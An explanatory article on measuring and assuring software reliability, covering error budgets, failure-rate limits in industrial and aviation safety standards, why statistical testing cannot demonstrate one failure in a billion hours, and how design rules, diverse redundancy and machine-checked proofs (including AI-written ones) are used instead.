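| 99.999% | 26 seconds | 10 |

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from the company's guide to running reliable services, recommends measuring reliability by the share of requests that succeed, because a worldwide service is rarely down everywhere at once. The number of failed requests that the reliability target allows is called the error budget. The team can release new code as long as some of the budget is left. If failures use it up, the team pauses releases and works on testing and reliability.

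A team can also use an error budget to work out how many bad changes it can tolerate. Suppose a team with a 99.9% target merges 1,000 changes a month, and each bad one takes the service down for 20 minutes. The budget allows two bad changes, or 0.2%. If the team learns to restore the old version in two minutes, the budget allows 21, or 2.1%. Recovering ten times faster helps about as much as making a tenth as many mistakes, and it may be much easier.

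Google sets availability targets by comparing costs and benefits. If a service earns $1 million, raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about $900, so the improvement makes sense only if it costs less than that. Google Cloud (2018) suggests that a team that repeatedly has 50 to 60 minutes of downtime against a 43-minute budget should ask whether its users mind. This is reasonable if the team has evidence about its users, but without that evidence it could turn any missed target into the new target.

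The budget works because one minute of downtime is much like another, so it doesn't suit failures that differ in kind. Google contrasts profile pictures that sometimes don't load with a fault that shows a user's private contacts to someone else, and says that shutting down the whole service would be appropriate in the second case.

### Failure rates in safety standards

Where a failure could kill people, standards limit the rate of failures per hour of operation. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* describes the four levels that industrial standards use. For airliners, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, sets limits based on how bad the failure would be.

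| Field | Level | Highest failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Level 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Industry | Level 2 | 1 in 1 million |
| Industry | Level 3 | 1 in 10 million |
| Industry | Level 4 | 1 in 100 million |
| Airliners | Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Airliners | Hazardous, such as a few deaths | about 1 in 10 million |
| Airliners | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

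HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, doesn't accept claims below one dangerous failure in a billion hours for systems in continuous use.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at one in a billion, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing.

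### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*). As with the rule of three, setting that chance to 5% gives the failure-free run that testers need to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below λ:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so *T* = 3.0 ÷ λ

For one failure in a billion hours, that means three billion hours without a failure.

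| Rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy running | With 1,000 copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion with a Bayesian calculation. If testers know only that a system has run for a billion failure-free hours, it has only an even chance of running for another billion without failing.

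Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini report that in a military-style command and control system, fixing 130 faults instead of 40 took about 12 times as much testing but less than quadrupled the average time between failures. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out takes another long period of testing.

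Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined whether faster testing could help. Its example was a system that should fail only about once in ten billion hours. If the system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could cover ten billion hours' worth of inputs in a little over a year. But flight controls handle about ten inputs a second, so testing the same number of hours' worth at that speed would take over a million years.

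Computers are now much faster, and engineers can run many simulated tests at once. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has shifted the limits of what testing can show. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is correct. They also stress that they never set one numerical limit for all software. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

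### What engineers use instead

Since nobody can run the tests, engineers rely on other kinds of evidence, each with its own assumptions.

*Design rules* govern how a team writes down requirements, builds the software and checks it. The FAA accepts this approach for systems too complex to test exhaustively, and expects more rigour where a failure would be worse. The approach assumes that a good process produces good software, but a good record is weak evidence that the process will work again. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has worked on all *n* earlier projects and there is no other evidence, the chance that it works on the next one is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in 12. A team that hands its programming to an AI agent has also changed its process, so its earlier record counts for less.

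*Independent safeguards* are meant to catch a failure before it does harm. This assumes they won't fail together. The FAA doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, and HSE recommends mixing technologies, such as adding a mechanical relief valve to a computer-controlled plant.

The assumption that failures are independent matters most when all the safeguards are software. Suppose three teams each write a version of the same program, the system uses the majority output, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail on the same run is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. At one run a second, that is about one failure in 93 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything up to about 1 in 100.

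An experiment by Knight and Leveson suggests that different versions of a program don't fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Some inputs are harder to handle, so where one programmer makes a mistake, another is more likely to make one too. AI models also tend to make the same mistakes, so asking three of them to write the program may add less protection than it seems to.

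### When a proof can replace sampling

A *formal proof* shows by logic that a program has some property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. In a machine-checked proof, a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. If an AI writes the proof, nobody needs to sample the steps or know how often the AI makes mistakes, because the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step.

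People still have to read the statement that the proof establishes. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a list of names and proves that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement too. The statement also has to include the condition that the output contains exactly the same names as the input. Similarly, code that ignores refunds could come with a valid proof that a customer's balance equals the sum of the charges.

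The statement is often much shorter than the proof, so people can usually check all of it. Someone who knows what the software is for should read every definition and assumption, and try a few examples where the right answer is obvious. Ideally, they won't rely on the AI's explanation of what the statement means.

Littlewood and Strigini described two weaknesses of proofs in 1993. First, a proof can contain errors, including errors introduced by the software that produces it, though they expected better techniques to greatly reduce these. Second, a proof concerns a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. A proof that a program brakes in time doesn't help if a sensor reports the wrong speed or the road is icier than the description allows. They thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems,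 but said no such problems existed yet.

By 2011 the tools had improved, but one complaint was that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. A company that uses AI to write proofs could start by keeping that record. Whenever proved software fails, its engineers could note whether the fault was in the statement that was proved, the assumptions about the outside world, or the proof checker.
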